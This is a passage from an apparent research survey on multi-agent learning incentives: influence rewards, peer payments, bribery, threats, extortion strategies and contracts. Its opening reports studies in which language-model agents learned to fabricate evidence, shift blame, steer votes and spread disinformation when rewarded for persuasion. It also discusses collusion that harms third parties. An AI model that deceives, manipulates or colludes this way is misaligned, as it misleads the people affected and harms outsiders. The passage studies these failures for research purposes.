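Crewmates trained both to identify the imposter and with the reward for speaking won twice as often as those trained only on winning and completing tasks. Most of the improvement came from training them to identify the imposter, and the reward for speaking added relatively little. The crewmates learned to accuse suspects and cite evidence, but often made the evidence up. The reward depended only on what the others ended up believing, so a convincing lie about the right suspect earned as much as an equally convincing true report. Sarkar and colleagues call this behaviour potentially dangerous outside the game. They trained the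 imposters with the same reward but reversed its sign, and the imposters learned to imitate the crewmates' way of talking and shift the blame.

In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026), Zhang, Zhai and colleagues rewarded models directly for influencing votes. In One Night Werewolf, the trained model played a character who knows who the werewolf is and wins by protecting it. The model chose an innocent player and was rewarded when the others voted for that player instead of the werewolf. All five models improved, but DeepSeek-7B's success at directing votes rose by 28.7% and Qwen3-4B's by only 2.1%. In Avalon, the model made one statement about a proposed team, and the others voted before and after seeing it. The reward depended on whether the group then approved or rejected the team as the task specified. All five models got better at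 producing the specified result.

Deception is part of both games, so these results show that models can learn to manipulate when rewarded for it, not that they would do so otherwise. Zhang and colleagues also found that trying to influence others can hurt players with good intentions. When they prompted untrained models playing for the villagers in Werewolf to plan how to influence others, Qwen3-4B's win rate fell from 21% to 12%, though the other four models did not get worse. When the prompt also told Qwen3-4B to keep track of who was likely to be a werewolf, its win rate rose to 34%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that persuasion without accurate beliefs can strengthen a group's mistaken suspicions.

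*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) provides clearer evidence of unrequested deception. El and Zou trained models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. On social media, a 7.5% increase in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. This happened even when the models were instructed to stay truthful.

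Similar methods also work on people. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured how far 19 models could shift the political views of 76,977 participants. Training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and prompting up to 27%. Where these methods increased persuasion, they also made the models' claims less accurate. More influential messages can therefore be less reliable, even without deliberate deception.

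These language-model experiments rewarded a particular change in someone's beliefs or choices. None used Jaques and colleagues' reward, which doesn't favour any direction of influence. But an influence agent that also learns from extrinsic reward has a similar incentive to steer others whenever it benefits more from one response than another.

### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to weight influence by its effect on the other agent's return. In the path example, the reward would then come from the last column instead of the influence column, so clearing the path would earn 0.4 and blocking it would lose 0.4. *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration* (2019) includes such a reward, EDTI, which measures how an agent's action changes other agents' expected rewards. However, the influencer has to know or estimate the other agents' rewards, which the original influence reward does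 not require.

Teams can instead use their shared reward to judge whether influence is helpful. *PMIC* (2022) warns that maximizing mutual information regardless of results can trap agents in a poor form of collaboration. Its method increases mutual information in successful runs and reduces it in unsuccessful ones. But judging whole runs may be too coarse. When Yu and colleagues compared methods on six StarCraft maps, PMIC won 69.4% of battles, less than the 73.3% for agents with no influence reward. SCIC, which does not check whether influence is helpful, won 78.1%. Yu and colleagues' method, which judges each step, won 86.0%.

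Rewarding an agent for another agent's return can favour harm to third parties, even when that return is measured accurately. In Harvest, an agent could raise its neighbour's return by showing it the last apples in a patch, leaving nothing for the rest of the group. Including everyone's return in the reward would fix this, but it requires more information. Agents may also be rewarded for good results they reach dishonestly, as the *Among Us* crewmates show.

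Limiting the reward to messages removes the incentive to block paths or trap other agents. It also removes the reward for helpful actions such as opening the box. In Jaques and colleagues' experiments, the message version had the lowest collective return of the three in Cleanup. Misleading messages remain possible, but a designer can limit them by requiring that listeners gain a minimum amount. In the recommendation game, suppose the recruiter must average at least 0.1 per student. If the professor recommends every strong student and a share $p$ of the weak ones, then

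$$\tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{2}{3}\,p \geq 0.1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \leq 0.35$$

The professor's best average falls from 0.67 to 0.57. Lin and colleagues added a margin to their constraint and found that a larger margin made the sender more honest. But the sender's designer has to impose the constraint and needs to know what the receiver values.

A third remedy is to penalize an agent for reducing what others can do. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) studies AI assistants that help one user at a bystander's expense. It defines disempowerment as a fall in the bystander's empowerment below its level under a reference policy for the assistant. If the path is the other agent's only way out, blocking it completely leaves that agent with one possible destination instead of two, an empowerment loss of $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. The assistant does not need to know what the bystander wants,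 which is useful because bystanders' goals are often unknown and vary widely.

But the designer has to choose the reference policy, and the agent needs a model of what others can do. The penalty also treats every lost option alike, so an agent would be penalized even for blocking a path that leads off a cliff. In Harvest, it would discourage agents from tagging one another out of play, although Perolat and colleagues' learners stopped overharvesting by doing so. It also would not apply to the prosecutor, because the judge remains free to acquit.

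## When payments become bribes, threats or exploitation

Peer rewards can do harm, although they may seem safer than influence rewards because the recipient gains something from a payment. The recipient may gain almost nothing from a deal that greatly benefits the giver, or it may accept a payment for harming someone else. Once the recipient relies on payments, the giver can also put pressure on it by stopping them.

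### Telling an offer from a threat

Kiener, in *Coercion*, defines an offer as a proposal to make someone better off if they comply, and a threat as a proposal to make them worse off if they refuse. Both definitions need a point of comparison, which the philosopher Robert Nozick called the baseline in an influential 1969 essay. In a game, the simplest baseline is the reward each agent would have got if nobody had proposed anything. The main kinds of proposal then differ as follows:

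| | Recipient complies | Recipient refuses | Third parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Offer** | Better off | No change | No loss |
| **Exploitative offer** | Slightly better off, while the proposer keeps most of the gain | No change | No loss |
| **Bribe** | Better off | No change | Worse off |
| **Threat** | Worse off | Even worse off | May or may not lose |
| **Extortion** | Worse off, because the proposer takes something of value | Even worse off | May or may not lose |

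The definition of exploitation follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which says a party exploits another when it uses its stronger bargaining position to keep most or all of the gains from cooperating. In everyday use, a bribe also gets the recipient to break a duty, such as an official's duty to the public. A reward table doesn't include duties, so it can show only that someone else loses.

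The difference between an offer and a threat matters for an agent's welfare but not for what it learns. Suppose player 1 either pays player 2 an amount $x$ for cooperating or fines it $x$ for defecting. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, the payment changes player 2's slope to $x - 1$, as shown earlier. Under the fine, player 2's expected payoff is

$$V_2 = -2 + 2\theta_1 - \theta_2 - x\,(1-\theta_2)$$

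The fine has the same slope as the payment, so an exact gradient learner makes the same update. But player 2 is always worse off by $x$ under the fine. If player 1 defects and $x$ is 1.5, a cooperating player 2 gets −1.5 under the payment and −3 under the fine. Player 1 gets −1.5 if it pays, but 0 if it only has to threaten a fine. A selfish agent that could do either would therefore prefer to fine. LIO prevents this by not allowing negative payments.

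Nozick's own conditions for coercion are stricter, because the coercer has to communicate a credible claim about what will happen if the victim refuses, and the victim has to give in partly to avoid that outcome. A policy-gradient learner doesn't meet these conditions if it only adjusts to penalties it has already received. Other philosophers define coercion by the power one party exercises over another, a definition that is easier to apply to such agents.

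### Is stopping a payment a threat?

Suppose cleaning a river costs an agent 1, and a harvester has been paying it 2 to do so, for a net reward of 1. The harvester then proposes to stop paying unless the cleaner also takes on a task that costs it 0.5. The cleaner gets 0.5 if it agrees and 0 if it refuses, since it would lose the payment and stop cleaning.

If the cleaner refuses, it gets 0 instead of the 1 it has come to expect, so the proposal is a threat relative to that expectation. But the cleaner would also have had 0 if the harvester had never paid anything, and relative to that baseline the proposal is only a less generous offer.

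Nozick discussed similar conflicts between baselines. In one of his cases, a slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip a beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer if the baseline is what usually happens, but a threat if the baseline is what morally ought to happen. In a case closer to the cleaner's, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, a drug dealer threatens to stop supplying an addicted customer unless the customer assaults someone. The customer expects the supply but has no moral claim to it.

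When the two baselines differ, Nozick uses the one that the recipient prefers. By that rule, the slave owner and the dealer are both making threats, and so is the harvester, because the cleaner would rather keep its expected payment. Harry Frankfurt objects, according to a university ethics handout, *Coercion* (2026), that a merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off than before but is only making a poorer offer. On Alan Wertheimer's view, a threat must leave the recipient worse off than it ought to be, so whether the harvester is making a threat would depend on whether it had an obligation to keep paying.

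A commitment made in advance would settle much of the dispute. If the harvester had agreed to pay for 100 episodes, stopping after 50 would leave the cleaner worse off than it expected and was entitled to be. Without such an agreement, the cleaner can limit its loss by going back to what it did before. But it may not be able to if it has cleaned for so long that its policy no longer harvests well. The harvester could then demand much more before refusing became the better option for the cleaner.

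How the cleaner came to need the payment also matters. David Zimmerman argues that an offer can be coercive if the person making it is also keeping the recipient from a better option. Suppose the harvester uses a tagging beam to keep its partner away from the apples, then pays the partner to clean. By Zimmerman's test, the payment is coercive if the partner would have preferred to pick apples without interference.

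### Buying cooperation at the lowest price

When only one agent can pay, it may pay the other to cooperate while defecting itself, as the LIO agent did when Yang and colleagues paired it with an ordinary learner in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The pair's joint reward was close to −3 per round, better than the −4 of mutual defection but worse than the −2 of mutual cooperation.

Suppose the payment $x$ must come out of the giver's own reward. If the giver defects while the recipient cooperates, the giver ends up with $0 - x = -x$ and the recipient with $-3 + x$. Compared with mutual defection, where each gets −2, the giver gains $2 - x$ and the recipient gains $x - 1$.

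| Payment | Giver's reward | Recipient's reward | Giver's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | −1.01 | −1.99 | 99% |
| 1.25 | −1.25 | −1.75 | 75% |
| 1.50 | −1.50 | −1.50 | 50% |
| 2.00 | −2.00 | −1.00 | 0% |

With a payment just above 1, the recipient ends up hardly better off than under mutual defection, and the giver does almost as well as under mutual cooperation, where each player gets −1. Their combined payoff is 1 lower than under mutual cooperation, and the recipient bears nearly all of that loss.

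In the experiment, payments weren't deducted from the giver's reward, so this calculation doesn't describe what happened there. The joint reward of −3 includes only the agents' rewards from the game. At the maximum payment of 3, the recipient would have received −3 + 3 = 0 in total, the same as the giver. The experiment therefore shows that one-sided payment can produce an inefficient outcome, but not that the recipient got a poor share. Deducting payments from the giver's reward is the obvious way to stop agents from creating reward out of nothing, but it would also give the giver a reason to pay as little as possible.

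Slow learning gives the recipient some protection, because a giver that wants cooperation soon has to pay more than the minimum. With exact gradients, the recipient's probability of cooperating rises at a rate proportional to $x - 1$, so it learns fifty times more slowly at a payment of 1.01 than at 1.50.

Yang and colleagues suggest letting agents reject incentives. But refusing a payment of 1.01 leaves the recipient with −2 instead of −1.99, so an ordinary learner would accept. Being able to refuse increases the recipient's share only if the recipient commits to rejecting any payment below a certain amount, such as 1.50. The giver would then have to pay 1.50 or go without cooperation. Another solution is to let both agents pay, as in the experiments with two LIO agents.

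### Extortion without payments

A player can also take most of the gains without a payment channel, by choosing when to cooperate. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 how to do this in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with strategies they called zero-determinant. A player using one looks only at the last round but can force a fixed relationship between the two players' average payoffs.

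Suppose the extortioner wants to gain three times as much as its partner, measured from the −2 each gets by defecting. The following strategy achieves this with the standard payoffs:

| Who cooperated last round | Chance the extortioner cooperates next | Change from last round | Extortioner's gain minus 3 × partner's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.8 | −0.2 | 1 − 3 = −2 |
| Extortioner only | 0.3 | −0.7 | −1 − 6 = −7 |
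| Partner only | 0.5 | +0.5 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column subtracts what the extortioner did last round, counted as 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, from its chance of cooperating next. In every row, this change is one tenth of the number in the last column. Over a long game the changes must average out to zero, because the frequency of cooperation cannot keep rising or falling forever. The last column must therefore also average zero, whatever the partner does. If $s_X$ and $s_Y$ are the average payoffs of the extortioner and its partner, then

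$$s_X + 2 = 3\,(s_Y + 2)$$

The partner does best by always cooperating. The extortioner then cooperates in five sevenths of rounds and averages −0.71, while the partner averages −1.57. If the partner always defects, both average −2. Whenever the partner raises its own payoff, the extortioner's rises three times as much, so a learner that only tries to improve its own score ends up giving the extortioner the best possible result.

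Despite its name, the extortioner's strategy is an exploitative offer if the baseline is mutual defection, since the partner gains 0.43 by complying and loses nothing by refusing. It is a threat if the partner could otherwise have expected mutual cooperation. The baseline for a repeated game therefore depends on what the players would have done without it.

Two players who both use the extortion strategy above end up defecting and get −2 each, while two cooperators get −1 each. Adami and Hintze argued in 2013 that such strategies therefore do badly in evolving populations once they become common. The same year, Stewart and Plotkin found that generous zero-determinant strategies, which accept a lower payoff than the partner if cooperation breaks down, do well in large populations. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund found that extortioners can still help cooperation to emerge by making defection unprofitable,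 though they do not usually remain common.

In an experiment by Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), participants held back cooperation from extortionate computer programs even though this reduced their own earnings. The extortionate programs earned more than their human partners but less than generous programs did. An ordinary learner does not give up earnings to resist extortion, and the shapers described earlier exploit such learners in much the same way as the extortionate programs.

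### What promised payments can do

Side-payment theory covers games in which players can make binding promises to pay one another before they choose their actions. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma example, both players cooperated after each promised to pay 1.5 for the other's cooperation. But the players also need a reason to make those promises. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2005 result by Jackson and Wilkie that unilateral promises do not produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

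The difficulty is clearer with different payoffs. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. A player who intends to defect can buy the other's cooperation for just over 1 and keep almost 4, which is more than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation. If the other player has promised to pay the defector for cooperating, the defector can cancel that incentive by committing to return the payment. Both players would like to be the buyer, but their payoffs never total more than 6, so they cannot both get almost 4.

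With the standard payoffs, a buyer ends up with just under −1 and mutual cooperation yields exactly −1, so this temptation narrowly disappears. The players would still try to pay less. If one promises 1.5 and the other only 1.01, both still cooperate, but the second player gains 0.49 at the first player's expense. Whether voluntary payments lead to mutual cooperation therefore depends on the payoffs, even when everyone keeps their promises.

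A promise can also change behaviour without costing anything. Monderer and Tennenholtz studied an outsider who promises players money depending on what they all do. In the Stag Hunt, hunting the stag together gives each player 4, hunting a hare gives 3, and hunting the stag alone gives 0. Suppose the outsider promises 3.5 to anyone left hunting the stag alone. Hunting the stag is now the better choice whatever the other player does, so both players hunt it and the outsider pays nothing.

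The same trick can destroy cooperation. Suppose the outsider instead promises 1.5 to anyone who hunts a hare while the partner hunts the stag. That player would get 4.5, compared with 4 for joining the stag hunt. Hunting hare is now better whatever the partner does, so both players do it and get 3 each. The outsider again pays nothing, because neither player hunts the stag. Deducting payments from the giver's own reward would not prevent this, although a cap on promised payments could. The trick would be harder to use on agents that learn only from payments they receive, because the outsider would have to pay them while they were still exploring.

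### Contracts that everyone must accept

Later work on side payments often requires all players to accept a contract before it takes effect. Tewolde and colleagues tested this with six language models in four one-shot dilemmas. Each model proposed payments that depended on the players' actions and always added up to zero. The players then voted on the proposals and decided whether to accept the winning one. If any player rejected it, all of them played the original game.

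Without contracts, the models almost always defected, and their average score was 7% of the way from universal defection to universal cooperation, compared with 80% with contracts. The models' explanations mostly cited self-interest, which suggests that payments can work on agents with no particular concern for others. Tewolde and colleagues also prove that a contract can make mutual cooperation stable between rational players, but rejecting every contract and defecting remains stable too.

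The gains were uneven. On a scale where universal cooperation scores 1, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56, and GPT-4o averaged 0.45. A player can score above 1 only if other players score below 1. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude Sonnet 4.5 as sometimes overly nice under contracts. A player can reject a contract it expects to be worse than the original game, but this right does not guarantee a fair share or stop the player from accepting a bad contract by mistake.

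Asymmetric games seem to be harder. In the Trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the proceeds. Most models proposed contracts that made cooperation stable in only 50–67% of cases in this game, compared with over 80% in the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), which tested contracts ranging from formal terms to ordinary language, also found that language-model agents do poorly in asymmetric settings. Real trade is often asymmetric, since one side usually has something the other needs, so these failures matter more than the good results in symmetric games might suggest.

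Everyone affected by a contract in *CoopEval* is also a player who can reject it, so the experiments provide evidence about side payments but not about whether models would agree to a bribe. Tewolde and colleagues warn that the same mechanisms could support collusion against people outside the agreement.

### Paying one agent to harm another

Suppose agent A wants B to do something that would raise A's reward by 5 but lower B's by 1 and C's by 10. A pays B 2 to do it.

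| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the action | +5 | −1 | −10 | −6 |
| Payment | −2 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Result** | **+3** | **+1** | **−10** | **−6** |

A and B both gain, so learning reinforces A's payment and B's action. C's loss appears in neither agent's update. LIO optimizes only the giver's own return, so it would lead A to make this payment just as it leads a harvester to pay a cleaner.

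Most of the remedies for exploitation fail here. A already funds the whole payment from its own reward and still comes out ahead. B can refuse the bribe but has no reason to. A cap below 1 would prevent the bribe, but it would also rule out every payment large enough to produce cooperation in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma. A contract between A and B would make the bribe more reliable, which would be worse for C.

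Formal definitions of manipulation can miss the problem too. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* defines manipulation as influencing another agent's action in a way that leaves that agent worse off, and cooperation as influence that leaves it better off. By this definition, A is cooperating with B, and nobody is manipulating C because nobody has changed what C does. The definition could also count losses to third parties, but a commenter on the proposal objected that almost any communication with a group lowers somebody's utility.

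When the total reward is fixed, a deal that benefits its members must harm someone outside it. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Anthony and colleagues, 2020) includes a game in which three players each choose between two actions. If two players match and the third does not, the pair share a reward of 1 and the third gets nothing. If all three match, each gets a third. When one player always makes the same choice, two ordinary learners gradually learn to copy that player and get a third each. If they agreed to choose the other action, they could get half each and leave the third player with nothing.

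The two learners face a social dilemma of their own, and solving it hurts the third player. Hughes and colleagues generated 1,000 simple three-player games at random and found that in 54% of them, some fixed strategy for the third player put the other two in a social dilemma. They also found that letting learners make contracts with each other helped them form alliances in a simulated economic competition. Better cooperation between two agents can therefore harm everyone else.

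One remedy is to let C pay B too. A would pay B at most 5, which would leave B with 4 after its cost. C could offer B slightly more than 4 to do nothing and still lose far less than 10. This restores the total to zero, but C now has to pay B to leave it alone. B would also have a reason to look for other harmful actions that someone might pay it not to take. If ten agents lost 1 each instead of one agent losing 10, none of them would be willing to pay more than 4 alone.

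A designer can protect C more directly by charging A and B for the harm. Together they gain 4 from their deal, so any charge above 4 makes it unprofitable. Charging for the full harm, which is 10 here, would still allow deals whose benefits exceeded the harm to others. The designer could instead let C veto the contract, but C could then block useful deals until it got a share. Both remedies require someone to know which agents are affected and how badly.

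### Punishing instead of paying

Fining an agent for defecting can produce the same learning as paying it to cooperate, but at a different cost. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) models a population that plays the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Some members always defect, some only cooperate, and others cooperate and also pay either to punish defectors or to reward cooperators. More successful strategies become more common over time.

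If a punishment costs its user $\epsilon_P$, a reward costs its user $\epsilon_R$, and a share $y$ of the population defects, the average payoffs are

$$\text{punisher} = \text{plain cooperator} - \epsilon_P\, y, \qquad \text{rewarder} = \text{plain cooperator} - \epsilon_R\,(1-y)$$

Punishers give up less payoff as cooperation spreads. When 1% of the population defects, a punisher gives up an average of $0.01\,\epsilon_P$ per game, while a rewarder gives up $0.99\,\epsilon_R$. Plain cooperators benefit from both without contributing, but as cooperation spreads, their advantage over rewarders grows and their advantage over punishers shrinks.

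Paying other agents is better for total reward than punishing them. Suppose a player gives up 1 unit of reward to raise or lower another player's reward by 2. Each payment then adds 1 to the total, while each punishment removes 3, because the punisher and the defector both lose. Nguyen and colleagues find that peer punishment increases cooperation most, but peer reward is better for welfare. Judging methods only by how often agents cooperate would therefore favour punishment even when it leaves the agents with less reward.

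The model also lets an outside institution reward or penalize each strategy. Nguyen and colleagues note that an institution might want to discourage peer rewards if it regards them as bribery, or peer punishment if it regards it as vigilantism. But penalizing those who reward or punish others reduces both cooperation and welfare. Only penalizing defectors is consistently effective. Subsidizing rewarders and punishers substantially improves both cooperation and welfare, while subsidizing plain cooperators has little effect.

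This is an argument against banning peer payments altogether, but the model cannot represent a bribe because its rewarders pay only cooperators and nobody outside the pair loses. A rule against bribes would have to target only payments that harm third parties.

### Incentive channels without checks

All these examples assume that agents use payments to pursue their own reward, but an agent might also want to damage the group. Yang and colleagues left open how to stop agents from misusing an incentive function. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much damage one malicious agent can do in *PIMbot*, which extends a framework from 2023. They used LIO agents in Escape Room, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, and ran some experiments with simulated robots.

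In Escape Room, false incentives from one agent brought the team's success rate close to zero after some early successes during exploration. LIO caps the incentives that its own agents produce, but this does not help if one agent can ignore the cap, so the recipients or the environment must check incoming incentives and enforce the limit. A cap reduces the damage from very large payments, but a series of small misleading ones could still teach an agent the wrong behaviour.

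Misuse did not always hurt the whole group. When the misbehaving agent ignored the others' incentives and pursued only its own extrinsic reward, it earned more than its partners. But in two-agent Escape Room, the team learned to solve the game in about 12,500 episodes instead of 20,000. Li and colleagues suggest that the others learned faster because one agent had become more predictable.

Having more agents than the task needed also helped. When one of four agents did nothing, the other three still solved an Escape Room that needed two at the lever, because the third could open the door. They failed when three were needed at the lever, because no one was left to open the door. The two-agent version failed for the same reason.

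The risk remains even without a payment channel. Li and colleagues also tested Reciprocators, which return help or harm through ordinary actions. Without interference, these agents succeeded in roughly 80–90% of cases across the three games. With one hostile agent, success fell to below 10% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and to nearly zero in the Stag Hunt, where everyone has to take part. Checks on payments would not have prevented these failures, because an agent whose cooperation the group needs can always withhold it.

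## How the methods compare on cooperation

Shaping, peer rewards and influence rewards make different demands on the agents and their designers. The table compares the standard version of each.

| Method | What an agent must know | Who bears the cost | Games it suits | Must others take part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LOLA-type shaping** | The other agent's parameters, payoffs and learning rule, though later methods need less | Nobody pays, but a shaper may exploit its partner | Repeated games where agents can react to past moves | No |
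| **Gifting** | Its own reward | The giver, or nobody if gifts come from a budget | Risky Stag Hunts, where cooperation needs help only at the start | Recipients must count gifts as reward |
| **LIO** | Everyone's actions, plus the recipients' policies or a model of them | Nobody, because payments are new reward | Small games with divided roles, such as Escape Room | Recipients must count payments as reward |
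| **Reciprocal exchange (MATE, DRIVE)** | Its own reward and its neighbours' messages | Nobody with MATE, the better-off agent with DRIVE | Coin and Harvest, where agents harm one another | Yes, both sides must follow the protocol |
| **Influence rewards** | The others' actions, or their policies in the basic version | Nobody, because the designer adds the reward | Games where one agent's moves or messages inform others | No |

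*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) separates peer incentivization, which assumes that agents can transfer reward, from opponent shaping, which does not. A transferred reward has no effect unless the recipient's learning algorithm counts it, so the recipient's designer has to agree to the scheme. Shaping does not require this agreement, and the opponent in Garcia Segura and colleagues' experiments was an ordinary learner that did not account for shaping. Shaping is therefore easier to use when the agents' designers have not coordinated, but the other side cannot opt out.

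### Inequity aversion, the usual yardstick

Researchers often compare a new method with inequity aversion, which Hughes and colleagues introduced to these games. An inequity-averse agent loses reward whenever others are doing better or worse than it is. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, write its reward as

$$\hat r_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(e_j - e_i,\, 0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(e_i - e_j,\, 0)$$

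Here $e_i$ is a running total of agent $i$'s rewards in which older rewards count for less. The weight $\alpha$ sets the penalty for being behind, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for being ahead. In Cleanup, a dislike of being ahead can lead a harvester to share the cleaning, while in Harvest, a dislike of being behind can lead an agent to fine those who take too much. The agent doesn't give rewards to other agents, but it has to see everyone's rewards.

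The Prisoner's Dilemma used throughout shows what the formula can achieve. If we use the payoffs of a single round instead of running totals, a lone defector is 3 points ahead of its partner, and the payoffs become:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3 − 3α, −3β |
| **Defect** | −3β, −3 − 3α | −2, −2 |

Once $\beta$ exceeds one third, cooperating is the better reply to a cooperator, but it is always the worse reply to a defector, and a larger $\alpha$ makes it worse still. So at best, inequity aversion turns this game into a Stag Hunt, where mutual defection is still stable.

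### DRIVE's comparison with its rivals

Altmann and colleagues ran one of the few direct comparisons of peer rewards. They trained DRIVE, MATE, LIO, inequity-averse and selfish agents in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in Coin with two and with four players, and in Harvest with twelve. They ran each method 20 times per game, with 4,000 training rounds of ten episodes in each run. All the methods used the same policy-gradient algorithm, so differences in the results should come from the incentives.

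In both versions of Coin, DRIVE and MATE agents took the largest share of coins in their own colour. DRIVE was slightly ahead with four players. In Harvest, the two also had the highest sustainability, with MATE slightly ahead. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, DRIVE cooperated about as reliably as the best of the other methods.

The study also reports results for LOLA and POLA in the Prisoner's Dilemma and two-player Coin, and DRIVE and MATE beat both in Coin. But Altmann and colleagues took the LOLA and POLA figures from earlier papers instead of rerunning the methods, because second derivatives take a lot of computation for deep networks. The comparison with opponent shaping is therefore much weaker than the comparison among peer rewards. Altmann and colleagues also designed DRIVE, and some of them had worked on MATE, the other leading method.

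Inequity aversion did poorly, but its settings explain at least part of this in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Altmann and colleagues used $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, following Hughes and colleagues. In the table above, these values give a lone defector −0.15 and its victim −18. The defector still does better than the −1 from mutual cooperation, and the victim does far worse than in the original game. The result suggests that the method needs tuning for each game, but it does not show how well a tuned version would do.

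### Changing the scale of the rewards

Altmann and colleagues then changed the rewards during training without changing which choices were cooperative. They used four schedules:

- **Linear increase:** rewards grow steadily to five times their original size.
- **Exponential decay:** rewards shrink to less than 2% of their original size.
- **Steps:** rewards start at ten times their original size and increase in steps to about fourteen times.
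- **Damped cosine:** rewards rise and fall, with ever lower peaks, and come close to zero three times.

MATE sustained cooperation only in Harvest under the linear increase. In all other cases its cooperation declined, sometimes to below the level of selfish learners. LIO's cooperation held steady under all four schedules in four-player Coin but clearly declined in the other games, especially under the damped cosine. DRIVE's cooperation was largely unaffected by the first three schedules. Under the damped cosine, it dipped when rewards were near zero and then recovered.

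Much of this happens because the payments are fixed in size. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, MATE's token of 1 becomes too small once the payoffs grow. Under exponential decay, the same token ends up worth about 55 apples. Most of Phan and colleagues' agents traded tokens instead of harvesting when a token was worth only four. Under the linear increase, the token's value falls from one apple to a fifth of an apple. MATE works with a wide range of token sizes in Harvest, which may be why it still worked there.

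LIO learns its payments, but only up to a cap, which Altmann and colleagues set at 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Under the step schedule, defecting gains an agent at least 10 per round, so no single payment within the cap can offset it. Under the linear increase, the gain passes 3 halfway through training. A designer who knew about the new scale could raise the cap or the token, but DRIVE has the advantage of not requiring that knowledge.

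Selfish learners were unaffected because they normalized their returns. Altmann and colleagues assumed that LOLA and POLA would also be unaffected, and plotted their old figures again. The schedules also suit DRIVE, because its theorems cover this kind of change.

In Harvest, DRIVE agents spent more time out of play after being tagged than MATE agents did, except under the step schedule, so DRIVE's steadier harvest came with more conflict.

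### What other comparisons found

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) reran both LOLA and the social-influence reward in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*. They trained each method with five random seeds in four games and gave all the agents an extra action for punishing others.

| Game | LOLA and social influence |
|---|---|
| Coin, two players | Learned to avoid some of the partner's coins, but not all |
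| Snowdrift, four players | Learned to clear the snow, but more slowly than the authors' own method |
| Stag Hunt, four players | Hunted hares |
| Foraging, twelve players | Failed to stop some agents from eating berries whose loss harms everyone |

Tang and colleagues' Stag Hunt result contrasts with Garcia Segura and colleagues' experiment, in which a shaper brought both players close to the maximum score. Garcia Segura and colleagues' players chose directly between stag and hare, while Tang and colleagues' agents had to find each other on an eight-by-eight map before they could catch a stag. A method that steers a partner toward one of two moves may not help agents discover a joint action that takes many steps. The experiments also used different shaping methods, since Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted M-FOS instead of LOLA.

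Tang and colleagues designed a rival method based on punishment, and it came first in all four games. Their plots show only rewards from the environment, so they leave out what agents lost by punishing and being punished. The group shares members with the one behind LASE, so Kong and colleagues' earlier test, in which LIO struggled in four games, is not fully independent of this one.

Kölle and colleagues compared gifting with MATE and MEDIATE, and their results favour reciprocal exchange. In the repeated game of Chicken, MATE and MEDIATE agents usually both gave way and earned high total rewards. With zero-sum gifting, one player exploited the other, and inequality came close to its maximum. But the comparison is uneven, because zero-sum gifts reduce the giver's own reward and the tokens used in MATE and MEDIATE do not. One of the researchers also worked on MATE and DRIVE.

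Later work contradicts the original result most clearly for inequity aversion. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, trained seven inequity-averse agents in Harvest. Their average collective return was −1,935, compared with 750 for Hughes and colleagues' agents. The agents almost stopped harvesting or fined one another for being ahead. Each fine lowers the total by 51, so a return this low implies at least 38 fines per episode. Hughes and colleagues' version also had fines, which suggests that the method can easily produce mutual punishment instead of restraint.

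In Cleanup, a strong penalty for being ahead made Mohamed and colleagues' agents stop eating apples, because an agent that has just eaten looks better off than one that is cleaning, even if apples are about to grow for the cleaner. Mohamed and colleagues got better results when each agent estimated how the others were doing instead of seeing their actual rewards. Each agent learned what its own experiences were worth, applied the same values to what it saw others do, and added an estimate of what they would earn later. So inequity aversion doesn't always require access to others' rewards. But when agents could see only part of the map, the estimates of future rewards became misleading and cooperation collapsed.

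*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides a fast, shared set of nine environments that would suit an independent comparison, but its own tests don't include LOLA, gifting, LIO, MATE or influence rewards. The closest method in those tests is a fixed exchange in which every agent gives away the same share of its reward. The table shows the group's return at different levels of sharing, where 0 means agents keep everything and 1 means another agent's reward counts as much as their own.

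| Game | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Harvest (open map) | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

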